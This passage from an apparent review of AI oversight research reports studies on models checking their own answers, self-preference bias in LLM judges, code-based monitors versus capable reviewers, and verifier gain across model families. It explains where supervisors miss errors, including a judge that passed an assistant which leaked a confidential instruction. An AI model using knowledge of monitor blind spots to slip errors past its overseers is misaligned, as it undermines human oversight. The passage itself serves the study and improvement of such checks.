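If similar models share errors, a model should be worst at checking its own work. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models, which answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. All six also accepted their own errors more readily than those of the other five, even though they weren't told which model had written each answer. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. If a model accepted half of the other models' errors, it would accept about 70% to 90% of its own at those ratios.

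Hiding the proposed answer and making the model solve the problem again did not help much. When the first answer was wrong, the second attempt repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79% of the time. Over five rounds with the verdicts as feedback, the models corrected at most 6% of their initially wrong answers on any of the five datasets.

Some researchers doubt that models favour their own work, because a judge may choose its own wrong answer when the question is too hard for it, and it might choose another model's wrong answer just as often. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. For example, if a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one 40% of the time, and prefers the substitute 36% of the time, only 4 percentage points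 are self-preference.

Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this correction removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent bias. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant, though some judges kept a clear preference. Gemma-2-9B's preference fell from 43.5% to 22.9% on one dataset. However, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that showing or hiding the writer's identity made little difference.

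These findings are compatible. Roytburg and colleagues compare wrong answers on questions that the judge itself got wrong. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, another model's wrong answer may be to a question the judge can solve, which makes the error easier to recognise. Much of the extra leniency could therefore come from the judge's missing knowledge rather than a preference for its own writing. That distinction matters for ranking models fairly, but a supervisor that approves an error it lacks the knowledge to recognise has still missed it.

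*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to verify their own solutions made them much more accurate at it, and that they also became better at verifying another model's solutions.

### Many narrow checks or one capable reviewer

One response to shared errors is to build the supervisor differently from the system, as many narrow checks written mostly in ordinary code. A program can test whether a refund exceeds the purchase price, whether a quotation appears in its source, or whether a car's path passes through a solid object. Such a program, like Jackson and colleagues' 32-line lidar monitor, does not inherit the model's errors, and engineers can verify it.

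The weakness of this approach is that someone has to think of each rule. Each added rule also brings its own false alarms.

A difference in form alone may reduce shared errors only modestly. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), language models translated each programming task into two formal specifications. When both were written in the same formal language, 25.2% of pairs had the same wrong meaning on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. When the two were written in different languages, these rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%.

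Narrow questions can help a model catch its own errors. In MirageCheck, a method by Jin and colleagues, the model produces an alternative to the proposed answer and identifies a visible detail that would decide between the two, such as which side of the body a shadow is on. A fresh session of the same model then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and its observation determines the verdict. An early version of this test overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones. The finished method reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the proposed answer. *VeriHarness* (2026) similarly argues that a model can find its own errors if it checks one specific claim by looking up a source or repeating a calculation.

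The opposite response is that only a supervisor with similar ability and knowledge can recognise subtle errors. A program has no rule for a plausible but mistaken reading of a contract, and a small model may not know enough law to notice the mistake. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, provide some evidence for this. They gave 18 models a piece of work by an AI agent and a single requirement, and asked whether the work met it. The scores average the accuracy on met and unmet requirements, so guessing gives 50%:

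| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 88.1% | 71.6% |

The small model was within seven points of the best one on research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens, but almost 18 points behind on coding sessions, which averaged 49,000. Even a narrow question can require a capable supervisor if the evidence is scattered through a long record. In one example, an assistant correctly refused to reveal a password-like key but disclosed a confidential instruction while explaining why. The judge noticed the refusal and wrongly passed the answer. A program that searched for the instruction's exact words could also miss a paraphrase.

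Developers can combine the two approaches. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors, half of which break a rule that code can test, while the other half require judgment:

| Supervisor | Rule-breaking errors caught | Errors of judgment caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 90% | 0% | 450 |
| Capable reviewer | 80% | 60% | 700 |
| Both, with unrelated misses | 98% | 60% | 790 |
| Both, but the reviewer shares the agent's misconceptions | 98% | 20% | 590 |

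Code helps in either case, but it cannot make up for a reviewer that shares the agent's misconceptions about cases that require judgment.

### Measuring ability and similarity together

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured both properties in a study of 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Each model solved problems and judged solutions by itself, by models from its own family, and by models from other families. The researchers measured a supervisor's usefulness by its verifier gain:

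gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right.

If a system is right 90% of the time, a supervisor that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a gain of zero.

Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges overall, which supports the view that ability makes a better supervisor. But stronger models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The gains from checking were smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, judges whose own solutions were more similar to those they checked accepted more wrong solutions and produced smaller gains.

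The results therefore favour a supervisor that is both capable and different. The link between similarity and gain may be partly an artefact, because two strong models often produce similar correct solutions, which leave little room for improvement. This does not explain why judges accepted more of the wrong solutions. Self-checking may add little for strong models because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

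Supervisors helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For a Sudoku, code can do much of the checking. Supervisors helped less with factual questions, such as those about biology, where code can't do much of the checking and a supervisor needs nearly the same knowledge to check an answer as to produce it.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) applies the idea behind Arguing Machines to language models, using a second model's reaction to an answer to predict whether the answer is wrong. It shows that the second model must be capable as well as different. In one set of comparisons between models of similar size from different families, the better of two signals based on the second model's reaction outperformed the first model's own uncertainty when the second model was at least 21 percentage points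 more accurate. When the two models' accuracies were within 8 points of each other, the first model's own uncertainty was the better predictor.
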